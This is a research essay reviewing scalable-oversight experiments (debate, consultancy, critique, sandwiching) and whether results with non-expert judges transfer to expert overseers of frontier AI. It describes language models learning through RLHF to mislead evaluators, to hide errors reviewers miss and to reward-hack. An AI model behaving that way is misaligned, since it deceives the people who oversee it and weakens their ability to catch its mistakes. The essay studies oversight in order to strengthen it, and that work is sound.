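# Do oversight experiments with non-experts predict how expert overseers of AI would perform?

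## Oversight experiments and the people who take part in them

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Supervision includes providing the labels, scores and criticisms used to train a model, and deciding whether to accept a finished model's output. Researchers test proposed methods by giving a person a question too hard to answer unaided, adding help from an AI system (or from someone playing the part of one), and counting how often the person answers correctly. Most participants are students, paid annotators or other people without training in the task, whereas the methods are intended for skilled people who oversee frontier systems, the most capable models of the day.

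### Why human feedback weakens

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This training favours true answers if people can tell them from false ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when people can't tell the difference, the model learns only to sound truthful.

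In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the task is to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside a folder called /safedir. The proposed solution works out the file's full path and checks that it starts with "/safedir". The code is tidy and has helpful comments, but it is insecure because the path of a file in another folder called /safedir-old starts with the same characters. An evaluator who does not program, or who is in a hurry, may well approve it, and the approval then rewards the model for writing code like this.

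In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave subjects a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. The tasks were reading comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset. RLHF did not make the models better at either task, but the subjects' false positive rate, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers as correct, rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The subjects might have caught more errors with more time, so these increases may reflect the time limit as much as a lack of knowledge.

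*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks for the model to copy. Other tasks are beyond the person's ability, but the person can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. For harder tasks, the person can't judge even a finished answer unless someone points out the flaw, and the alleged flaw may itself need checking. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an example that even an expert would find very hard to evaluate directly, in which an AI agent completes a whole research project in quantitative social science.

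### Five ways of helping an overseer

An overseer is the person who evaluates an AI system's output. A protocol is a fixed procedure the overseer follows to reach a verdict with AI help. For example, the overseer might have to decide whether the function above stops users from accessing files outside /safedir, which it does not.

In debate, two AI systems or two people argue for opposing answers, and the overseer, called the judge, picks the winner. Suppose one debater says the function is secure because it works out the full path first, which defeats some common tricks. The other offers the path /safedir-old as a counterexample. A judge who has never programmed can still compare two strings of characters and see that the second debater is right. Irving and colleagues base their hope for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training systems to win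 debates also trains them to be honest.

"AI safety via debate" supports using debate to oversee AI with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast but limited algorithm H replaces the judge. Alone, H can settle only questions it can compute directly, written H(q). If one adviser supplies a statement x, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some x passes the check. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some x passes whatever the reply. Each further round adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). With perfect play and a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

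Unlike H, people make mistakes, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human carries out the check wrongly. An overseer's skill would affect the guarantees through the human error rate, which cannot be derived mathematically.

Consultancy is debate without an opponent. An adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions before deciding. In the function example, a coin toss determines whether the adviser argues that the function is secure or insecure. Michael and colleagues designed this comparison condition as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one unreliable source. It is harsher than actual RLHF, since a model trained that way may be right far more than half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024),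 in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, accept that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate to beat. Researchers still use it, most recently in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

In open consultancy, which Roger named in a 2024 post of the same title, the adviser argues for its own answer. If it answers that the function is secure, the judge hears only the case for security. Kenton and colleagues tried this with weaker language models as judges, and the judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. The open version matches everyday use better, because nobody assigns a deployed model a wrong answer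 to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise compares debate with a consultancy in which the adviser is not forced to argue for false answers.

Critique is a narrower kind of help, in which a model writes down what is wrong with an answer and the overseer decides whether the complaint is valid. OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, did this for the function, warning that users could get round the check by giving folders similar names. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that annotators reported about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw model-written critiques. For code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases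 with naturally occurring errors. OpenAI adds that critic models sometimes report problems that don't exist and mislead the people they are helping, and that even an expert with a critic model may fail on an extremely complex task.

The simplest protocol is conversation, in which the overseer asks the model whatever seems useful. For example, the overseer might ask what the check does and whether /safedir-old would pass it, then ask again in a fresh chat to see if the answer changes. Kenton and colleagues liken this to open consultancy, which is a fair comparison, though the overseer directs the exchange much more in a conversation.

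### Sandwiching

To test a protocol, researchers need to know whether the overseer reached the right answer, which is difficult if the model has more relevant knowledge than anyone available. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so its advice could plausibly be better than that of strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, however, it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user would. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had succeeded.

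Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it is and people who are more capable, then helping the less capable group match the judgments of the more capable one. In medicine, doctors would be the more capable group. For code, she suggested software engineers as the more capable group and people who cannot program as the less capable one. For translation, the less capable group might know one of the two languages and have only a dictionary for the other.

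Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an experimental design with three parties:

- The non-expert participants understand the task and try in good faith to do it well, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge.
- The model has most of that skill or knowledge, but does not use it reliably.
- The expert evaluators can oversee the task properly, and serve only as a reference.

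Experts take no part until the end of the experiment, and participants can't use anything experts have written before then. In the medical case, a group of non-clinicians would have to get sound advice from the model without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. They might, for instance, accept an answer only if the model gives it consistently across many differently worded prompts.

The experiments have two loops. In the inner loop, the participants keep adjusting the model, or how they use it, until they are satisfied that it performs well. Experts then examine the result and compare it with what a model achieves under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again, until they can say whether methods of that type work, how often they fail and how much harm the failures would do. The ultimate aim is a method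 that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, without experts to check the result. Bowman and colleagues present the participants' position as analogous to the one everybody will be in with more capable models. Most of the argument depends on treating a non-expert working with a 2022 model as a stand-in for an expert working with a much better one.

Their own experiment relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it, and an answer key replaced the experts because the tasks were multiple-choice questions with known answers. Participants who chatted with the assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did unaided. Because no experts took part, the researchers could not measure how well an expert would have done with the same assistant, and had to compare their results with published estimates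 of expert accuracy. Kenton and colleagues replaced the non-experts as well, using language models to save money and time.

### Debates without any AI

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed social science experiments in which people take the place of AI systems, because AI systems at the time could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Two people would play the AI debaters and a third would judge.

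In the version they found most interesting, two experts in a field debate before a lay judge. One argues for an answer that the field accepts, the other lies, and the judge may check a limited set of facts, such as a sentence from Wikipedia. They tried this informally with a question from theoretical computer science. In the first debate, the judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

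Irving and Askell also listed what makes a good task. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false answer must look plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, and the full argument must be too long for them to write out. Some facts must be checkable, since nobody can usefully debate a hidden coin toss. The task should avoid "tells" that might give away a lying person but not a lying AI system, such as the extra time a person needs to lie. There must be enough questions and people for statistics. Ideally the task also resembles real work, and it may target a known bias. They acknowledged that several of these conditions conflict. For example, a game in which debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and may each reveal a single pixel, meets many of the conditions but is quite unrealistic.

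### Three meanings of "expert"

In ordinary use, an expert is someone who knows the subject, such as a clinician or a software engineer. Bowman and colleagues use the word roughly in this way. Other experiments use it for people who simply have access to more information. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the "experts" are debaters who have read a short story, and the "non-expert" judge has not read it. The judge could close most of that gap by spending half an hour with the story, but a gap in medical knowledge would take much longer to close.

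Irving and Askell note that skill at judging arguments may be quite different from domain knowledge, and that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", and guessed that debate might work only for judges above some threshold of ability. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study were far from average in this skill. The 19 participants both debated and judged. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

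Overseers also differ in their experience evaluating AI, meaning their knowledge of how models tend to go wrong. Bowman and colleagues' participants gained some of this as they worked, learning to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. A surgeon may have none of this experience, while a full-time annotator who knows no surgery may have a great deal.

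### Who oversees frontier systems

Some of today's overseers are hired professionals. Platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A feature on the Chinese news site ifeng, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes people writing ideal answers and detailed criteria for what makes them ideal. It also reports Mercor's own count of about 30,000 professionals working on its platform each week. People doing such work also include underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

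Staff at AI laboratories also oversee AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These people know their subject and have long practice with AI, but they lack time. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight well before its difficulty does. Most oversight experiments model a shortage of knowledge, so they may miss the problem these experts face.

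Bodkin and colleagues also state that no frontier laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. That was still true of the public record in early December 2026, with one near-exception. In June 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into the process its trainers use to label answers, but the announcement described a plan and gave no results from production. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature even to rank debate against its alternatives for AI agents in commercial use.

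There is therefore no published field record of professionals using these protocols on frontier systems, and the case for them rests on theory and on experiments whose participants are mostly non-experts. If a protocol makes students or paid annotators more accurate than they were under a stated baseline, does that predict what it would do for a lawyer grading a model's legal advice or an engineer deciding whether to approve a model's code?

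## What must carry over from participants to expert overseers

An experiment on non-experts can support several predictions about expert overseers, and some of them may hold while others fail. Suppose students judge debates about a model's legal advice and reach the right verdict 62% of the time, compared with 50% when they read the advice alone. A researcher could draw four conclusions about lawyers:

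- Level: lawyers judging the same debates would also be right about 62% of the time.
- Sign: debate would make lawyers more accurate, by some amount.
- Size: debate would make lawyers more accurate by about 12 percentage points.
- Ranking: if students gained more from debate than from written critiques, lawyers would too.

### Levels, signs, sizes and rankings

Sign, size and ranking all concern the protocol effect, which is the change in accuracy that a protocol causes. For a group g:

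effect(g) = accuracy of g under the protocol − accuracy of g under the baseline

A prediction of the effect's size also predicts its sign, and predicting the sign means ranking the protocol against the baseline. None of these predictions requires students and lawyers to be equally accurate. A predicted gain of 12 points would be correct if lawyers' accuracy rose from 80% to 92%, whatever the students' accuracy was.

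The level of accuracy is the least likely result to carry over. Researchers pick questions that their participants find hard, so the 50% baseline reflects the choice of questions as much as the students' ability. Lawyers would probably have a different baseline.

Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010) make a similar distinction for online experiments in general in *The Online Laboratory*. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and reproduced three classic results from psychology and economics. They argue that such experiments estimate changes reliably but levels much less reliably. Even for changes, they care most about the sign, and they note that researchers often measure the magnitude later, in specific populations.

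Horton and colleagues argue that theories in psychology and economics usually describe people in general, so a reasonably broad group of participants is a good guide. They compare this with drug trials, in which healthy volunteers can show whether a drug is safe but only patients can show whether it works. They accept that a theory about a select group needs a sample that matches it. Whether people fall for fluent but wrong answers is close to a question about people in general, but testing whether debate helps lawyers grade legal advice would require lawyers.

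In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell put some of their hope in rankings. They doubted that an absolute result, such as 90% confidence that one form of debate finds the truth, would survive the move to more advanced AI. They thought it more likely that one form would remain better than another. However, they had a change of debaters in mind, and a change of judges can reverse a ranking, as in these invented figures:

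| | Lay judges | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 80% |
| Protocol A | 62% (+12) | 81% (+1) |
| Protocol B | 56% (+6) | 87% (+7) |

Both protocols help both groups, so the direction of the effect carries over, but the ranking does not. A laboratory that chose A over B because of the lay results would lose six points of expert accuracy. This could happen if A mainly explains background that experts already know, while B catches slips that anyone can make when reading quickly. Experts have less room to improve, but that does not fully explain the reversal, because A removes 24% of the lay judges' errors and 5% of the experts', whereas B removes 12% and 35%.

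### Reweighting the participants

When participants vary in knowledge, researchers can estimate the effect at each level of knowledge and recombine the estimates to match the experts. They divide people into strata, groups that share whatever changes the effect, and calculate:

target effect = sum over strata of (effect in the stratum × the stratum's share of the target population)

*When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld, 2026) uses the same formula for a population's average effect. The formula works only if people in the same stratum respond alike inside and outside the experiment, and if every stratum in the target population also appears in the sample.

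Suppose a protocol adds 12 points for people who know little about the subject and 6 for people who know a moderate amount. If 70% of the participants know little and 30% know a moderate amount, the experiment's average effect is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.2 points.

In a group of experts where 20% have middling knowledge and 80% have high knowledge, the average effect would be 0.2 × 6 + 0.8h = 1.2 + 0.8h, where h is the effect on people with high knowledge. The experiment included nobody with high knowledge, so it gives no estimate of h. If h is between −5 and +5, the average effect on the experts is between −2.8 and +5.2. Even the top of that range is only about half of the 10.2 points in the experiment, and the bottom has the opposite sign.

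The limits of −5 and +5 are assumptions. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range. If the high-knowledge experts score 90% under the baseline, they can gain at most 10 points and lose at most 90, and the calculation goes as follows:

| Assumption added | Range for h | Effect on the expert group |
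|---|---|---|
| None | −90 to +10 | −70.8 to +9.2 |
| The protocol costs high-knowledge experts at most 5 points | −5 to +10 | −2.8 to +9.2 |
| It gains them at most 5 points | −5 to +5 | −2.8 to +5.2 |
| It does not make them less accurate on average | 0 to +5 | +1.2 to +5.2 |

We only need to assume that h is above −1.5 to conclude that the effect on the expert group is positive, but we need a fairly precise value for h to estimate the size of the effect.

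Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, shows that leaving a group out of a study causes an error equal to the group's share of the target population multiplied by the difference in effect between that group and the rest. In the example, a researcher who treated all the experts as having middling knowledge would predict a gain of 6 points. This is too high by 0.8 × (6 − h) points, which ranges from 0.8 when h is +5 to 8.8 when h is −5. Neither adjusting the data afterwards nor measuring more about each participant removes the error.

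Huang's example is a programme in northern Uganda that gave cash grants to young adults. In the experiment, the grants increased vocational training by about 337 hours. Reweighting by age, gender, education and assets reduced the estimate for the wider region to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had filled in an application and passed a screening, so reweighting could not estimate the effect on people without the initiative to apply. Similarly, if an experiment recruits only crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, reweighting cannot account for any relevant trait they all lack, such as years of legal practice.

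Other differences, such as the time limit, the pay or the model, apply to everyone in an experiment. Boyarsky and colleagues study this problem with microcredit experiments, where interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differed by country. To predict the result in Bosnia from six other countries, they had five independent comparisons and nine terms describing the lending environment. More borrowers in each country would have made that country's estimate more precise without adding a comparison.

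One of their numerical examples can be adapted to oversight. One experiment tests people with neither subject knowledge nor practice in evaluating AI, and another tests people with both. The protocol effect is 12 points larger in the second group. If the effects of knowledge and practice are additive, together they account for the 12 points, but the researchers cannot tell how much each contributes. A surgeon who has never evaluated a model has only the knowledge. If neither contribution can exceed 10 points, the surgeon's knowledge adds between 2 and 10 points, and recruiting thousands more people of the same two kinds would not narrow that range.

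Non-expert samples can still be useful for deciding what to test next. Li and colleagues model a small trial whose results are tested for statistical significance to decide whether a larger trial goes ahead. In their model, the best sample is a single uniform group when the budget is very tight. Which group to choose depends on the size of the effect expected in it, how well that effect predicts the effect in the target population, and how much recruitment costs. A representative sample is best when the budget is large. A small experiment on students may therefore be a sensible way to choose protocols to test on lawyers, provided that the trial on lawyers is then run.

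### Two readings of the non-expert proxy

Reweighting requires researchers to know which differences between people matter. In scalable oversight, that depends on what they take a non-expert participant to represent.

On the relational reading, a non-expert overseeing today's model represents any human overseeing a stronger one, so only the capability gap (the difference in skill or information between overseer and model) has to match. Sandwiching relies mostly on this reading. On the population reading, a crowdworker represents a professional, so the two must also be alike in training, motivation and awareness of the limits of their own knowledge.

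The case for the relational reading is that an overseer's expertise is relative to the model's. If models come to know far more law than any lawyer, lawyers overseeing them will be in roughly the position that students are in with today's models. The knowledge gap between today's lawyers and today's models would then be too small for an experiment to represent that situation, and students would be a better proxy for future lawyers.

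Some evidence from language models suggests that whether a critic helps depends on its advantage over the judge, rather than on the judge's own ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings in which a weaker model judged a stronger one's solutions to code or logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.) The judge's own ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. The benefit appeared where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because five pairings are too few to establish it. They also describe work by Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared protocols at a fixed gap in Elo ratings, which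 are used to rank chess players, and found that debate succeeded most often.

It is less clear how to measure a gap between a person and a model. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) observes that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, so a model may be ahead of its overseer on one part of a task and behind on another. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that optimisation concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A model trained to satisfy lawyers would tend to keep the errors that lawyers miss, which may not be the ones students miss. A lawyer and a student could therefore need different help even if they trailed their models by the same margin.

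An advantage of the population reading is that the experts it refers to exist, so researchers can recruit from the professions that AI laboratories already hire from and measure how their members differ from crowdworkers. Traits other than knowledge could also plausibly affect a protocol's results. For example, a lawyer who feels responsible for the verdict might look up every case that a debater cites, while a crowdworker paid by the task might not.

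*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers some support here too. In the two pairings without a benefit, the judges checked the solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Checking is a habit of the judge, and could vary between people who face the same gap. However, the critic was also no better than the judge in these pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit was missing because the judges checked less or because the critic had no advantage over them.

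Researchers could test both readings by pairing students with a weaker model and lawyers with a stronger one, so that each group trailed its model by the same amount. If the protocol effect differed between the groups, something besides that gap would matter, which would refute the relational reading. If the effects were equal despite clear differences in training, motivation and self-knowledge, participants would not need to match experts on those traits, which would refute the population reading. Giving both groups the same model would not settle the question, because the lawyers would have different traits and also face a smaller gap.

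### The threshold hypothesis

Whether an oversight protocol helps or harms may depend on the judge's ability. Irving and Askell suggest that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge can follow an argument they would not have thought of, and will correct a bias once a debater points it out. A weak judge favors arguments that fit their biases, so debaters learn to make those arguments and the verdicts get worse. If so, debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it.

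Majority voting has an exact threshold of this kind, at 50% individual accuracy. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

If the threshold exists and lawyers are better judges than students, a debate protocol that helps students should help lawyers too, while one that harms students might still help lawyers. Positive results would then carry over to experts more safely than negative ones. Irving and Askell reach the opposite conclusion about changes in the AI. They believe alignment is harder for more advanced systems, so they would find a negative result easier to believe than a positive one. The two arguments conflict for experts who oversee frontier systems, because these experts differ from students in a laboratory both in how well they judge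 and in how advanced the AI is.

Irving and Askell called their hypothesis "only intuition". They cautioned that the region between harm and help could be very wide, and that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. They also did not know whether people in general are above or below it.

Recent experiments with language models as judges do not fit a simple threshold in initial accuracy either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of statistical significance (p = .068). The two models started with almost the same accuracy, so a threshold would not explain why their results differed. Non-expert people started with far lower accuracy and gained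 from debate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a weakened judge benefited more from extra turns of debate than the standard judge did. With a rebuttal, training under the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge achieved without one. We would expect the opposite if weak judges gained least, though both judges may have been above the threshold.

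### Superjudges

Any threshold would apply to skill at judging arguments. Irving and Askell distinguish this skill from domain expertise, though they cite evidence that expertise reduces bias. A lawyer could know far more than a student about contracts and still be worse at telling which of two debaters is honest. A protocol that helps students might then not help lawyers, even if the threshold hypothesis were true.

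Irving and Askell took their idea of a "superjudge" from the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. For years, some amateurs in the project predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These superforecasters succeeded because of particular methods and habits of thought, and they improved with practice and teamwork. Even brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters more accurate one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that the same would be true of judging debates, and that this skill would transfer between subjects, although expertise often does not.

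A laboratory can train its overseers and remove those who judge badly, so an experiment might need to represent people from any profession who have passed a test of how well they judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the training of judges as part of the protocol's design. It also distinguishes random errors, which a protocol can overcome by asking enough people, from systematic errors.

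The distinction matters because overall accuracy does not reveal it. When every judge on a panel is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among enough judges removes nearly all the errors if they are random and independent, but none if the same fifth of the questions misleads everyone. One filter Irving and Askell propose compares each judge's verdicts with those of other judges. That would miss a shared error, because judges who make the same mistake agree with one another. To find superjudges, researchers therefore have to start with questions whose answers they already know.

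## How experiments create a gap between overseer and model

An oversight experiment needs participants who know less or can do less than the model. Researchers have created this gap by hiding a text from participants, limiting their time, or setting questions that require knowledge or skill they lack. Some have replaced participants with weaker language models. Participants keep every ability the experiment does not take away, so they may reach the right answer through abilities that would not help them if they faced a real gap in expertise.

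### Hidden text

Most of the evidence that debate helps people comes from questions about the science fiction stories in QuALITY. Each story is about 5,000 words long, and the judge sees only the question, two possible answers and the passages the debaters quote. Software marks every quotation that matches the story word for word, so debaters cannot pass off invented text as evidence. General knowledge barely helps with obscure fiction. In 91% of the debates Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's starting confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%.

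Their participants completed 413 sessions. Judges chose when to stop, and received a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The researchers penalized extra rounds because debaters with unlimited rounds could eventually quote the whole story, which would close the gap completely.

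Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = .04). Their average scores were −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. A judge who stops at once and gives each answer a 50% probability scores −1. The average judge in a consultancy did worse than that because the penalties for long sessions and confident mistakes outweighed the gains from correct verdicts.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference too small to detect. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

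Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved language models' debates by having GPT-4 Turbo draft each argument 16 times and keeping the draft that another model found most persuasive. They hired 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation company that recruits by referral. After a training phase they kept 21, chosen for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. They avoided selecting on accuracy because a real overseer has no answer key. The 21 judges then practised for five weeks before giving 953 verdicts on 47 test questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

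Khan and colleagues also define a measure of how much of the gap a protocol closes:

gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

In this formula, an "expert" is anyone who has the story. The researchers did not test such people themselves. They took 89% accuracy from QuALITY's creators as a lower bound, because the researchers had kept only the clearest questions. Debate recovered 97% of the gap (28/29) if readers of the story would score 89%, and 70% if they would score 100%.

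Either figure is impressive, but the judges could understand a quotation as well as the debaters could. Once judges saw the right passage, they were no longer at a disadvantage on that point. Khan and colleagues' analysis of the wrong verdicts fits this. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Invalid reasoning by the judge contributed to only 2% of the errors in debates and 4% of those in consultancies. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo was most accurate when it saw quotations without arguments and least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations.

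These experiments therefore show that debate can reveal evidence to someone able to interpret it. A patient, for example, may read the decisive line of a pathology report and still not understand it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a limited kind of expertise gap and their result may not extend to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning.

Hiding text from the judge resembles one situation that professionals face. A lawyer who checks a model's summary of ten thousand documents has not read them and depends on what the model quotes. But the lawyer would know what kind of clause to ask for, and a judge of science fiction stories has no equivalent advantage.

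### Time limits

Two earlier experiments on the same dataset found no benefit from debate. In both, the judges could open the story but did not have enough time to read it.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 5,000 tasks with a 98% approval rate. Of the 400 who took a short reading test, 249 passed, and 194 of those became judges. They had 90 seconds to read the story. Freelance writers had prepared one argument for each answer, with supporting quotations. Accuracy varied with how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Judges were right on 63% to 70% of questions with the story alone and 72% to 74% when they also saw the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy further, leaving it at 68% to 72%.

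Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that debaters needed a chance to answer each other. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, they hired 32 judges through the freelancing site Upwork, kept the best 16 after a pilot, and allowed five minutes for each judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

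Debate worked when the text was hidden and failed when it was merely hard to read in time, but other differences between the experiments could also explain these results. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with the story plus good quotations, which is a demanding baseline, while Michael and colleagues compared it with an adviser who lied half the time. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' study also responded to a live judge, while those in the earlier studies wrote their arguments in advance.

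The 90-second limit may not have created much of a gap. When shown arguments, the median worker answered after 57 seconds, and in a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy. Workers earned 15 cents a task plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so a slow, careful worker could easily earn less per hour than a quick one. The experiment may partly have measured how much effort people will make for that pay, and a professional with a duty to the client might try harder.

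A person short of time could do the task if given longer, but someone without mathematical training could spend a week on an advanced proof and be no closer to checking it. Time limits better model the overloaded engineer who approves code without reading it. Even then, the engineer would probably find more bugs in five minutes than a novice would, because the engineer knows where bugs tend to be.

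### Missing knowledge

Specialist exam questions come closer to what people usually mean by an expertise gap. Bowman and colleagues used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. They hired participants through the data-labelling company Surge AI. They excluded one of the five in the MMLU group because that person scored 84% unaided, while the other four scored 57%. The excluded participant also outscored the model, so there was no gap to study. The exclusion makes sense if only the gap between person and model matters, but it removed the participant who might have shown most about how a well-informed overseer would use the assistant.

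People who don't know a fact can often still tell whether an explanation of it is coherent. Multiple-choice questions also help by letting them rule out options without knowing the answer. Specialists have little use for some of their knowledge in this format. A doctor reading a treatment plan may notice that it never mentions kidney function, but the options in an exam question are fixed and usually leave nothing out.

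*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) argues that a gap in information is a poor proxy for a gap in capability. People can spot a logical inconsistency more easily than they can make up for having no domain knowledge, and a sufficiently sophisticated lie can fool even a knowledgeable judge.

Participants' beliefs can also differ from the model's. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment with judges selected on the recruitment site Prolific for their mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19.

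### Missing skill

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes the most direct attempt to create a large skill gap, which researchers at New York University abandoned after two pilots. Judges who had never programmed saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Language models argued for the answers in debates or consultancies, and the judges could use a search engine. The researchers applied the relational reading directly, reasoning that if non-programmers could judge such debates accurately, human experts might be able to supervise AI systems that understand things no human does.

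They hired five judges through Pareto, all of whom had already worked on Khan and colleagues' debates. In each pilot the five completed ten debates and ten consultancies:

| | Questions | Model | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | Easier | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Pilot 2 | Harder | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 correct | 9 of 10 correct |

These numbers are far too small to show that debate did harm. If two of the 20 verdicts in the first pilot would have been wrong with or without a debate, both would be among the debate verdicts by chance 24% of the time.

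The researchers do not count the result against debate either. They were worried by how well the judges did in consultancy. An adviser who can program should be able to convince a judge who can't of a wrong answer at least fairly often, but the models could not. On easy questions the models knew the right answer, and Claude 3 Opus tended either to refuse to argue against it or to switch sides. On harder questions it argued for wrong answers more willingly, but the model defending the right answer also made more mistakes. The researchers concluded that they needed models without the usual honesty training.

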